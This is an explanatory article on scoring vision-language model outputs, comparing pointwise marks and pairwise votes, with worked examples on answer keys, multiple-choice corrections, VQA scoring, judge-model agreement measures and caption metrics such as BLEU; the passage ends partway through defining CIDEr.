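# Pointwise and pairwise evaluation of vision-language models

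## What vision-language models produce and the two ways of scoring it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can write a caption for a photograph or give the value of a bar in a chart. There are two basic ways to score its outputs. Pointwise evaluation scores each output by itself, for instance as right or wrong, or on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairwise evaluation compares two outputs for the same input and records which is better.

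Most current VLMs have the three parts described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, commonly one for each small patch. A language model reads the prompt and generates the reply piece by piece, in a form that depends on the request. A fusion mechanism connects the two, so that each new piece can depend on the image as well as the preceding text.

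Suppose a vision-language model is given a photo of a wet city street with a red bus and two cyclists. If asked to classify the scene, it returns a class label, "outdoor". If asked how many cyclists there are, it returns a letter when the prompt lists four options and a short answer, "two", when it doesn't. If asked to describe the photo, it writes a caption, which may be one sentence or twenty. If asked whether the street would suit a child learning to ride, it writes a long, open-ended reply with reasons and advice.

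An answer key is enough to score class labels and multiple-choice letters, and usually short answers. Researchers therefore like to frame vision-language tasks as classification, where they can report accuracy, as *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes. An answer key can't list every good description of a street, and the same survey lists captioning as harder to score automatically because it is open-ended.

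### The two formats

Pointwise evaluation is a function *s*(image, question, answer) that returns a number. The number can be 0 or 1, a degree of similarity to a reference (a human-written or checked answer), or a mark on a scale. The evaluator may also give the judge a rubric, a set of written criteria that define each mark.

Pairwise evaluation is a function *p*(image, question, answer A, answer B) that returns A, B or tie. Some evaluators omit the tie option, which makes the comparison a forced choice.

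*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions for models that act as judges, which give either a score from 1 to 5 for one response or a preference between two. It adds a ranking of several responses at once, which amounts to a batch of pairwise verdicts. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats scoring against a reference as a separate format. This is pointwise evaluation with an extra input, because the judge receives two texts but scores only one.

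*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) includes prompts for evaluating captions in both formats. The pairwise prompt contains two captions, the question "Which caption describes the image better?", and four criteria: accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance. It requires a forced choice between "Answer 1" and "Answer 2". The pointwise prompt requires a score between 0 and 1 for a single caption.

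Scores are easy to convert into pairwise verdicts: the output with the higher score wins. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), a large study of detailed captions, did this with automatic caption metrics and declared a draw when two scores were within a set threshold of each other. But knowing only that A beat B is not enough to recover the score A would have received.

### One photo, two captions

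Suppose that the nearer cyclist in the street photo is bareheaded, and that two models describe the scene.

- Short caption: "A red bus and two cyclists."
- Rich caption: "On a wet street, a red bus waits at a stop outside a bakery while two cyclists ride past, the nearer one in a yellow helmet."

The short caption is correct and thin. The rich caption has far more in it, and one detail is wrong. Pointwise marks for the two depend heavily on the rubric:

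| Rubric | Short caption | Rich caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if every statement is true, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One point for each correct detail | 4 | 7 |
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 |

In the count of details, the short caption gets credit for the bus, its colour, the cyclists and their number, and the rich caption also gets credit for the wet street, the stop and the bakery. On the five-point scale, a judge might take two marks off the short caption for thinness and two off the rich one for the helmet, leaving both at 3. This score places both captions in the middle of the scale and allows comparison with other models' captions of other photos. But it doesn't rank the two captions or show that they fail in opposite ways.

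Equal marks are common. *GenArena* (2026), a study of judging edited images rather than text, reports a test of the VLM Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct on pairs in which one image was better than the other. The model marked each image from 0 to 10. It gave both images the same mark in 23.5 percent of the pairs and gave the worse image the higher mark in another 18.2 percent. A finer scale might break some of those ties, but it would not correct the reversals.

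In a pairwise comparison, a person sees both captions at once. She may notice the helmet only because one caption mentions it and the other does not, and look back at the photo before she votes. If she still votes for the rich caption because the bakery and the rain matter more to her, the record is a single entry, "rich over short". This ranks the two captions, which the pointwise scores of 3 did not. But it omits her reasons, the size of the gap, and whether either caption was any good. The entry could have been the same if both models had wrongly described a beach. A tie doesn't show quality either, since both captions could be excellent or useless.

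Asking a judge to compare two answers can also lead it to prefer one when both are equally good. Khan and colleagues took correct answers to questions about images and altered some harmlessly, for example by paraphrasing them. Human reviewers confirmed that these changes deserved no penalty. With the simplest prompts, four judge models gave the original and altered answers the same score in 43 to 50 percent of cases. When the same judges compared the two directly, they picked the original as better more than 80 percent of the time.

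### Three kinds of judge

A fixed rule, a person, or a judge model can compute either *s* or *p*. A judge model is a model prompted or trained to evaluate other models' outputs. *MME-Survey* (2024) sorts evaluation methods into similar categories and notes that people cost the most and scripts the least.

A fixed rule is a short program. In the survey's example, a model replies "The answer is A" to a multiple-choice question whose key is B. The program finds the letter A by pattern matching, compares it with B and marks the reply wrong. This is fast, but it fails when the pattern does not cover the model's wording. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) therefore use a language model only to identify which option a reply chose. For captions, a rule can count the words that a caption shares with a reference. The same rule can decide a pair by choosing the caption that shares more words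 with the reference.

*MME-Survey* calls human judges the most effective because the models are ultimately for human use. But human judges are slow and expensive, and in a small panel the tastes of one or two members can change the result.

A judge model can handle open-ended answers at a fraction of that cost. But it has biases, such as sensitivity to the order of two answers, and different judge models can give quite different results for the same outputs. So judge models need evaluating too, and researchers usually do this by comparing their verdicts with those of human annotators on the same items. Park and colleagues define closeness to human judgment as the goal of every judging format. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), a study of generated images, is a typical case. Experts and four candidate VLM judges labelled the same 2,400 outputs, and the researchers kept the judge that matched the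 experts best.

### Measures of agreement and correlation

"Matched best" can mean several things, and the differences matter when one reads the numbers.

**Accuracy** is the share of answers that match an answer key. A VLM that answers 7 of 10 questions about the street photo correctly has an accuracy of 0.7. The term also applies to judges. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests VLM judges across languages, uses pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that the dataset lists as preferred.

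**Agreement** is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It is calculated like accuracy, except that neither judge's verdicts are treated as the correct answers.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for chance. If *P* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a person and a judge model each vote on 20 pairs of captions, each pair with one short and one rich caption. Each chooses the rich caption 16 times. They agree on 16 pairs, 14 where both chose rich and 2 where both chose short, so *P* is 0.8. If each had chosen the rich caption at random 80 percent of the time, they would be expected to agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. Had both split their votes evenly between short and rich, *C*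 would be 0.5 and the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. In *Order Is Not Layout*, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.81 and the worst 0.47.

**Pearson correlation** measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of paired numbers follow a straight line. It is calculated by multiplying the two numbers' differences from their own set's mean in each pair, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. If people give four captions the marks 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 because the judge is always exactly one point lower. Yet they never give the same mark, and kappa is about −0.23. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a two-stage test for models that score text answers. Of 54 judge models, 36 correlated with the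 human consensus at 0.80 or above. Only 27 of those also passed the second stage, which used kappa to check whether a judge agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

**Spearman correlation** is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of raw numbers. If people score four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an automatic metric gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, the order is identical, so Spearman is 1, while Pearson is about 0.89. If the metric swaps the top two captions, Spearman drops to 0.8.

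These measures do not share a scale, and some studies report a different one for each format. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early test of VLMs as judges, compared the models' 1-to-5 scores with human scores by Pearson correlation, and their pairwise verdicts with human verdicts by accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest judge in the test, had a correlation of 0.490 on scores and an accuracy of 0.636 on pairs when ties were allowed. Random guessing gives a correlation near 0 but an accuracy near one third, so the gap between the two figures is not in itself evidence that GPT-4V is better at pairwise judging.

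### Single items and rankings of models

Many evaluations use verdicts on individual photos to rank models, and a judge can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Suppose people compare captions from models X and Y on 100 photos and prefer X's on 70. Two automatic judges each agree with people on 80 of the photos. The first judge's 20 disagreements are scattered at random. It switches 14 photos from X to Y and 6 from Y to X, so X still leads by 62 to 38. The second judge's disagreements all favour Y, whose captions are longer. It switches 20 photos from X to Y, so the models tie at 50 each.

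Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in real captions. METEOR, a metric that matches a caption's words and their synonyms with those of a reference, agreed with human annotators on 57.6% of caption pairs. VDC-Score, which breaks the reference into questions and answers and has a language model check the caption against them, agreed on 55.7%. Yet VDC-Score's ranking of the models was closer to the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.890, compared with 0.785 for METEOR. METEOR's errors tended to favour particular models. Its win rates for the models were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 when OpenAI's GPT-4o was the judge.

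A text-only judge can disagree with users on many individual comparisons and still rank models almost as they do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.302 with the users' votes, but its ranking of the nine competing models correlated with the users' ranking at 0.967. The kappa was low partly because each comparison had only one user's vote, and partly because the researchers had excluded votes for a tie, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

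However, averaging does not bring every judge's ranking close to the users'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.052, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.217 with the users' ranking. Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted that rankings would stay close to the human one even where single verdicts did not match human verdicts. By the threshold they had set, the prediction failed.

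## Scoring one output at a time: answer keys and rating scales

Pointwise evaluation is simplest when every question has a known answer. A conventional image classifier outputs one of a fixed set of classes, so comparing its output with the answer key is trivial. But a VLM writes free text, so the evaluator has to decide which answer the text matches.

### Matching text to a class

ImageNet-1k, the best-known test of image classification, sorts photos into 1,000 classes, such as "suspension bridge" and "lens cap". *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on it under several scoring procedures. In one, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and asks for the one that best describes the main object. The program converts the reply to lower case and counts it as correct only if it exactly matches the right class name. In another, the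 prompt contains no list. A text encoder turns the reply and each class name into vectors, and the class whose vector is nearest to the reply's counts as the model's answer.

Even when the prompt contained the list of classes, LLaVA-OneVision gave a reply outside it for 26.8% of the photos and GPT-4o for 5.3%. Some of these replies are correct. For example, Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge" for a photo labeled "suspension bridge", which fails an exact match even though the Brooklyn Bridge is a suspension bridge. Kisel and colleagues therefore added a procedure that keeps the list in the prompt but uses the text encoder to map any reply outside it to the nearest class.

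| Model | List, exact match | List, nearest class | No list, nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

LLaVA-OneVision scores 21 points below InternVL3.5 under exact matching but 3 points above it when the models are given no list of classes. Earlier studies had found that VLMs always did worse without a list. Kisel and colleagues attribute that result to the studies' matching method, which searched each reply for the class name. Matching replies to classes with a text encoder is also error-prone. The encoder assigned only 38.75% of Qwen3-VL's replies outside the list to a correct class.

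### Multiple choice

Offering a few options removes most of the matching problem. The prompt contains the question, four options lettered A to D, and an instruction to reply with one letter. The scoring program then has to find that letter in the reply. It might look first for a reply that is a single letter, then for "the answer is" followed by a capital, and then for the wording of one of the options. A program that just takes the first capital between A and D will misread "A bus blocks the view, so C" as an answer of A.

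Blind guessing among *n* options gives an accuracy of 1/*n*, or 25% with four. A common correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

A model that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%, and the correction returns 60%. This assumes that the model guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of them will guess correctly more often.

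The correction also doesn't help with models that favour a letter. A model that always replies "A" scores 100% on a test whose key is always A. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask each question four times, moving every option along by one place each time so that the right answer appears once under each letter. The model gets credit only if it picks the right answer all four times. MMBench, a large multiple-choice benchmark for VLMs, uses this method, called "circular evaluation". A model that always replies "A" now scores 0, and random guessing succeeds on an average of one question in 4⁴ = 256. The model that knows 60% of the answers scores about 60% without any correction. But the test takes four times as many calls to the model.

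The choice of wrong options can greatly change a model's score on a multiple-choice test. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 625 ImageNet photos, varying the wrong options. With three random classes, it scored 99.6%. With three classes that a conventional classifier tends to confuse with the right one, it scored 90.7%. With all 999 other classes, it scored 74.7%.

### Short answers

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image in a word or two. People often word the same answer differently, so the VQA benchmark of 2015 collected ten human answers to each question. If *m* of the ten people gave the model's answer, the model scores

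min(*m*/3, 1)

Suppose we ask ten people "What is behind the bus stop?" about the street photo in the previous section. Six answer "bakery", two "shop", one "store" and one "bread shop".

| Model's answer | Matching people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bakery | 6 | 1 |
| shop | 2 | 0.67 |
| bread shop | 1 | 0.33 |
| patisserie | 0 | 0 |

An answer earns full credit if at least three people gave it and partial credit if only one or two did. The benchmark's scoring program first removes articles and punctuation and turns number words into digits. It then applies the rule ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and averages the results. This lowers the score for "shop" from 0.67 to 0.6.

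The rule handles small differences in wording well, but it fails when a model gives a correct answer that nobody else gave. "Patisserie" and "a bakery with a striped awning" both score 0 here. Disputed questions cause the opposite problem. If five people say that the nearer cyclist looks young and five say that he doesn't, "yes" and "no" both score 1, so a model can't get the question wrong.

### Errors in the key

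A model can also lose marks because the key is wrong. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to list every ImageNet class they saw in each of 31,250 ImageNet photos from 625 classes, where the original key allows only one class per photo. By the new labels, 37.9% of the photos showed more than one class. A further 4.3% showed none, and another 9.6% showed at least one class but not the one on the original label, so the original label was wrong for about one photo in seven.

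Models whose training data included ImageNet's labels can learn to repeat such errors. EVA-02, a conventional classifier of this kind, agreed with the original labels on 90.1% of the photos. Only 86.2% of those labels were correct, so EVA-02 must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 3.9% of them.

Relabelling narrowed the gap between EVA-02 and the VLMs. GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 stayed at about 90%. Some of GPT-4o's gain came from more lenient scoring, because the new labels gave credit for naming any class in the photo and counted every answer as correct when the photo showed none of the classes. The same rules applied to EVA-02, but its score did not rise.

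The new labels also contained errors. Annotators rechecked the photos where the old and new labels conflicted, comparing both labels with answers from two models without knowing the source of each. When GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label, they accepted its answer about half the time, either as a replacement or as an additional label. On the rechecked photos, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 55%, although its answers had not changed. Annotators may have accepted some suggestions just because they saw them, so the second set of labels may slightly overstate GPT-4o's accuracy.

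### Questions that models can answer without the image

A correct answer doesn't prove the model used the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models of the time, without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. Many replies included confident descriptions of images the models had never received.

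Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from guessing. Asadi and colleagues used a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 68% and 31%, which means it kept 45%. That is still a lot, since MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

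Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading VLM they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model can't process images, it must have exploited patterns in the questions and answer options.

Benchmark makers usually look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check misses some of them, because GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the prompt left the image out without saying so. Asadi and colleagues instead ran three models without the images, didn't tell them anything was missing, and dropped every question that at least one model answered correctly. This left only 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions.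 On those, GPT-5.1's score fell to 67.1%, and it went from eight points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.1 points behind, a gap of about five questions, which is too small to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is better.

This filter removes many sound questions too. If three models guessed blindly and independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of the questions. So although the filter removed three quarters of MMMU-Pro's questions, not all of those were necessarily flawed.

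The problem also varies widely across subjects. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten domains, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in one domain and by 77.3 in another. Reporting the score without images next to the normal score would let readers tell these cases apart.

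### The main benchmarks in late 2026

The best models now answer most MMMU-Pro questions correctly. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) leaderboard with 90.64%, and the next three models were within 1.6 points. Vals AI, an independent tester, has since archived the benchmark. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon share the top score of 89%, and Gemini 4 Argon has 88%. In May 2024, GPT-4o led on MMMU, the easier predecessor of MMMU-Pro, with 62.8%.

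Scores this close are weak evidence of which model is best. With 1,730 questions and an accuracy of 90%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points in either direction. It is also unclear how many of the remaining errors are the models' and how many are in the answer key. If the key had the same error rate as ImageNet's labels, a perfect model would score below 90%.

Newer tests leave the best models further from a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) uses 161 tasks about scientific images and gives the models tools for running code and inspecting the images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are correct. This rule is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a model with an 86% chance of success on every attempt would score only about 64% (0.86³ ≈ 0.64). Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with that score, completing 103 tasks,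 two more than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis found that many models could solve a similar number of tasks at least once in three attempts, but that the top scorers did so more consistently.

### Test scores and everyday use

Most benchmarks test one skill at a time, while a user's request may need several at once. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who uploaded a sudoku and asked for its first row as text, with a 0 for each empty cell. GPT-4V gave the five digits correctly and in order but put all four zeros at the end, so its answer was useless even though it would have passed a test of reading digits.

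Lu and colleagues ran an arena where users chatted with two anonymous VLMs about images the users supplied, then voted for the better model. Ratings from these votes broadly followed scores on MMMU, with some large exceptions. CogVLM scored 32.1% on MMMU and Claude 3 Haiku 50.2%, yet CogVLM had the slightly higher arena rating, 1016 against 1002. Both numbers are valid because they cover different tasks. MMMU tests university subjects, while the users mostly asked the models to recognise, describe or analyse what was in an image. These models are long out of date, but the mismatch between exam questions and users' requests doesn't depend on which models are tested.

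### Marks on a scale

For a long description or a piece of advice, which no answer key can cover, the evaluator usually asks a person or a judge model for a mark, most often from 1 to 5. A rubric for the accuracy of a caption might read:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement is true |
| 4 | One small detail is wrong |
| 3 | Several small details are wrong, or one that matters |
| 2 | The caption gets a main object or action wrong |
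| 1 | The caption describes a different scene |

An overall mark of 3 hid the difference between the short and rich captions in the previous section. Separate marks would show what is wrong with each. The short caption might get 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, and the rich one 4 and 5. But anyone who wants a single ranking still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy and completeness.

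A general rubric also has to fit every image, so it can't mention the bakery or the helmet, and some evaluators therefore write criteria for each item. Suppose the question is whether the street suits a child who is learning to ride. The criteria might be mentioning the wet road (weight 3), the bus pulling out (weight 2) and the lack of a cycle lane (weight 1). An answer that mentions only the wet road and the lack of a cycle lane scores (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67. The judge only has to answer yes or no to each criterion, which is easier than choosing between a 3 and a 4.

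Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) takes this approach much further. It has 200 tasks from Google DeepMind in which a model works from visually complex files, such as architectural drawings or clinical scans, and produces a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. Each task has about 70 weighted criteria. Some are basic checks that any good model should pass, and the headline score counts only the harder ones. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 57%, in November 2026.

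The judge in this benchmark is GPT-6 Luna, whose pairwise verdicts matched users' votes little better than chance in Han and Kim's text-only experiment. That result is a reason to compare its decisions on individual criteria with experts' decisions. It doesn't show that the model is a bad judge here, because checking whether a spreadsheet contains a particular figure is a different task from predicting which answer a user will prefer.

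### Checking claims one by one

An evaluator can also take the criteria from the answer itself. A language model splits the answer into small claims, and a judge checks each claim against the image. The rich caption makes eight:

- The street is wet.
- There is a bus.
- The bus is red.
- The bus is at a stop.
- The stop is outside a bakery.
- There are cyclists.
- There are two of them.
- The nearer one wears a yellow helmet.

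The rich caption makes eight claims, seven of them true, so its precision, the share of claims that are true, is 7/8 = 0.875. The short caption makes four claims, all true, so its precision is 1. Precision alone rewards models for saying little. To count omissions, the evaluator needs a list of what a good caption should contain. If that list has ten details, including the seven that the rich caption gets right, the rich caption's recall, the share of listed details it covers, is 7/10, and the short caption's is 4/10.

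The result depends on how the language model splits the text into claims. If it splits "wears a yellow helmet" into two claims, that the cyclist wears a helmet and that the helmet is yellow, both are false and precision drops to 7/9, or 0.78. Counting claims also gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight, unless the evaluator adds weights. A caption for a blind pedestrian would lose as much for getting the colour of the bus wrong as for getting the traffic light wrong.

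### Why marks drift and bunch

Two people can agree about which captions are better and still give different marks. Suppose Ana gives a 4 to any caption with one small error, and Ben gives it a 3. If Ana marks all of model X's captions and Ben marks all of model Y's, X will score higher even if the captions are equally good. Having both people mark both sets of captions solves this, because Ben's strictness then affects X and Y equally. Subtracting each person's average mark also helps, as long as everyone has marked a similar mix of captions.

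One person's standard can also shift during a session. After ten poor captions, a mediocre one looks good. A rubric with an example for each mark reduces both problems, because raters can compare a caption with these examples instead of with the last few captions they saw.

Scores bunch together because most outputs of current VLMs are decent and deserve a 4 on a five-point scale. Raters who are unsure also tend to avoid the ends of the scale, and judge models do something similar. A longer scale only partly helps. In the GenArena study of edited images, Qwen3-VL gave many tied scores even on a scale from 0 to 10.

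### The probability-weighted mark

A judge model offers one way to separate outputs that have the same mark. Before it writes a mark, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the digits 1 to 5. Normally the evaluator sees only the digit that the judge writes, which is usually the most probable one. The probability-weighted mark uses all five. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of mark *k*, then

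weighted mark = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

or, for short, the sum of *k* × *p*(*k*). Here are two answers for which the judge prints "4":

| | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Printed mark | Weighted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.15 + 2.00 + 2.25 = 4.4 |
| Answer 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.75 + 2.40 + 0.75 = 3.9 |

The judge nearly gave the first answer a 5 and leaned towards a 3 for the second, but the printed marks don't show this difference. If the probabilities of the five digits don't add up to 1, the evaluator first divides each probability by their sum.

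The method needs access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Without them, the evaluator can ask for the mark twenty times, with some randomness in the judge's replies, and take the average. Repeating is also better when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because once it has written "this deserves a 4", the probability of a 4 is close to 1 and the weighted mark is almost the same as the printed one. Repeating the whole process captures the cases where the reasoning would have gone differently.

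Weighting makes scores more fine-grained but not more accurate. If a judge scores every answer one point too low, the weighted scores will also be one point too low.

### People and models marking audio descriptions

An audio description is a spoken account of what is on screen, for blind and low-vision viewers. Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, had 25 people and 19 VLMs mark the same 30 descriptions. These belonged to ten YouTube videos, including film trailers, a makeup tutorial and a lesson about bald eagles. Each video had one description by a volunteer and two by VLMs. The raters gave marks from 1 to 5 on six dimensions:

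- **Accurate:** the facts are right.
- **Prioritized:** the important things come first.
- **Consistent:** terms and tone stay the same throughout.
- **Equal:** the description preserves the video's meaning without distortion or bias.
- **Description method:** the narration fits into natural pauses where possible, and stops the video only where necessary.
- **Timing and placement:** the narration comes at the right moment and doesn't cover dialogue.

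Three accessibility experts had already marked all the descriptions. Do and colleagues used the mark that at least two of the experts gave, or the middle one if all three differed. A rater earned 2 points for matching this mark, 1 for being one mark away and 0 for anything further off.

Do and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that jointly estimates each rater's ability and each item's difficulty. In its simplest form, a rater with ability θ succeeds on an item with difficulty *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ)). When ability equals difficulty the probability is 0.5, and when ability is one unit higher it is 0.73. The version in this study handles scores of 0, 1 and 2 points. Since everyone marked the same descriptions, the model ranks raters in the same order as their total points would. It is mainly useful for showing which descriptions were hard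 to mark and which raters were erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of the 25 people were erratic on several dimensions.

People did slightly better than VLMs on most dimensions, but the two groups overlapped on all six. The VLMs were weakest on description method. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that some narration could have gone into pauses in the dialogue, but the clip had no pauses.

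The points are a limited measure of how well a rater judges, because they reward closeness to the experts' scores and ignore the rater's reasons. A rater who gave every description a 3 would earn at least one point whenever the experts gave a 2, 3 or 4. For one description of an origami video, the experts gave a 3 for consistency. One person gave it a 1 and explained that the narrator had called angles a "slight curve". Gemini 3 Flash gave it a 4, with an explanation that mentioned "a minor inconsistency" but didn't identify it. The model earned a point and the person didn't, although only the person's comment would help anyone fix the description. Do and colleagues found this pattern throughout. The VLMs' scores were about as close to the experts' as people's were, but their explanations were usually vague.

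A VLM's score on an answer-key test didn't predict how well it rated outputs. Seven of the VLMs had published scores on Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark about videos. The Spearman correlation between these scores and rating ability was −0.75, and GPT-4o mini, which had the lowest Video-MME score, was the best rater. With only seven models, this may be due to chance, and the correlation weakens to −0.40 without the two Gemini 2.5 models, whose scores came from their developer. Do and colleagues present the result as an illustration, but it doesn't support choosing a judge by its benchmark scores.

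### A harsh judge of video descriptions

*Grounded Human-Attributed Description and Activity Recognition in Videos* (Paranjape, Nazarovs et al., 2026) uses VLM judges to score captions about individual people in videos. The judges score from 1 to 5 for correctness (how much of the caption is true), completeness (how much of the truth is in the caption) and, for descriptions of a person's appearance, uniqueness (how easily a viewer could pick out the right person). Correctness and completeness correspond to precision and recall. The prompts define only scores 1 and 5, so the judge has to interpret the scores in between.

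The judges often seemed too strict. In one video, only one man was standing, so the phrase "the standing man" in a caption identified him perfectly, but the judge gave it 1 for uniqueness. It also gave 1 for completeness to a caption that covered some of what the man did. Paranjape and colleagues report that such low marks were common for both criteria, and advise using the marks only to compare models. The impression of strictness comes from examples, since they did not collect human marks for the same captions.

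Their results do show how much the level of the marks depends on the judge. Amazon's Nova Pro and the open model Qwen2.5-VL 32B marked the same captions of people's activities. A caption passed if it got at least 4 for correctness and 3 for completeness. On one of the two datasets, the pass rates were:

| Model that wrote the captions | Judge: Nova Pro | Judge: Qwen2.5-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 1B, with the new training method | 50% | 90% |
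| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, with the new training method | 46% | 89% |
| InternVL3 1B | 41% | 88% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 8% | 53% |

The pass mark exaggerates the difference between the judges. Without the new method, InternVL3 1B received an average completeness score of 1.94 from Nova Pro and 3.28 from Qwen2.5-VL. The pass mark of 3 lies between these averages, so a gap of 1.3 in the average score became a gap of 47 percentage points in the pass rate.

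Comparing models with each other works better, though not in every case. Both judges rank the same model first and the same model last, but they disagree about the order of the three in between. They also disagree about whether the new training method improved Qwen2.5-VL 3B on this dataset. Paranjape and colleagues are right that a harsh judge can still compare models, provided that it is equally harsh on all of them and the models differ enough in performance.

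## Image captions: from word overlap to side-by-side votes

Researchers have tried both formats most fully on image captioning. For about a decade they scored captions pointwise, mostly with programs that compare a caption with human-written references. The captions were short, averaging about ten words in COCO, the standard dataset. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a server that scored every team's captions with the same code. It used BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and ROUGE (a relative of BLEU), which became the usual metrics to report.

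### Counting shared words

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how much of a caption's wording also occurs in the references. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "a red bus" is a 3-gram. The common version, BLEU-4, calculates the share of the caption's *n*-grams that occur in a reference, for each length from one to four, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. To keep repetition from inflating the score, BLEU counts a repeated word only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so "the the the" usually gets credit for one "the". It also penalizes captions shorter than the references.

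Suppose the reference is "Two cyclists ride past a red bus". The caption "Two cyclists ride past a red car" gets a main object wrong. But it shares 6 of its 7 words with the reference, 5 of its 6 2-grams, 4 of its 5 3-grams and 3 of its 4 4-grams:

BLEU-4 = (6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) = (3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.81

The caption "Two people on bikes pass a scarlet bus" is correct, but its BLEU-4 is 0 because it shares only the words "two", "a" and "bus" with the reference, and no 2-grams.

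Real captions can overlap even less. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) quotes two captions of one COCO photo: "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". They mean nearly the same thing but share no words.

METEOR matches words between the caption and the reference more loosely. It accepts words with the same stem or meaning, so "scarlet" can match "red", though "people on bikes" still doesn't match "cyclists". It combines precision with recall, giving more weight to recall, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

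CIDEr compares a caption with several references and gives more weight to rare wording. As Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, define it, the weight of an *n*-gram is its frequency in the sentence multiplied by

log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the *n*-gram)

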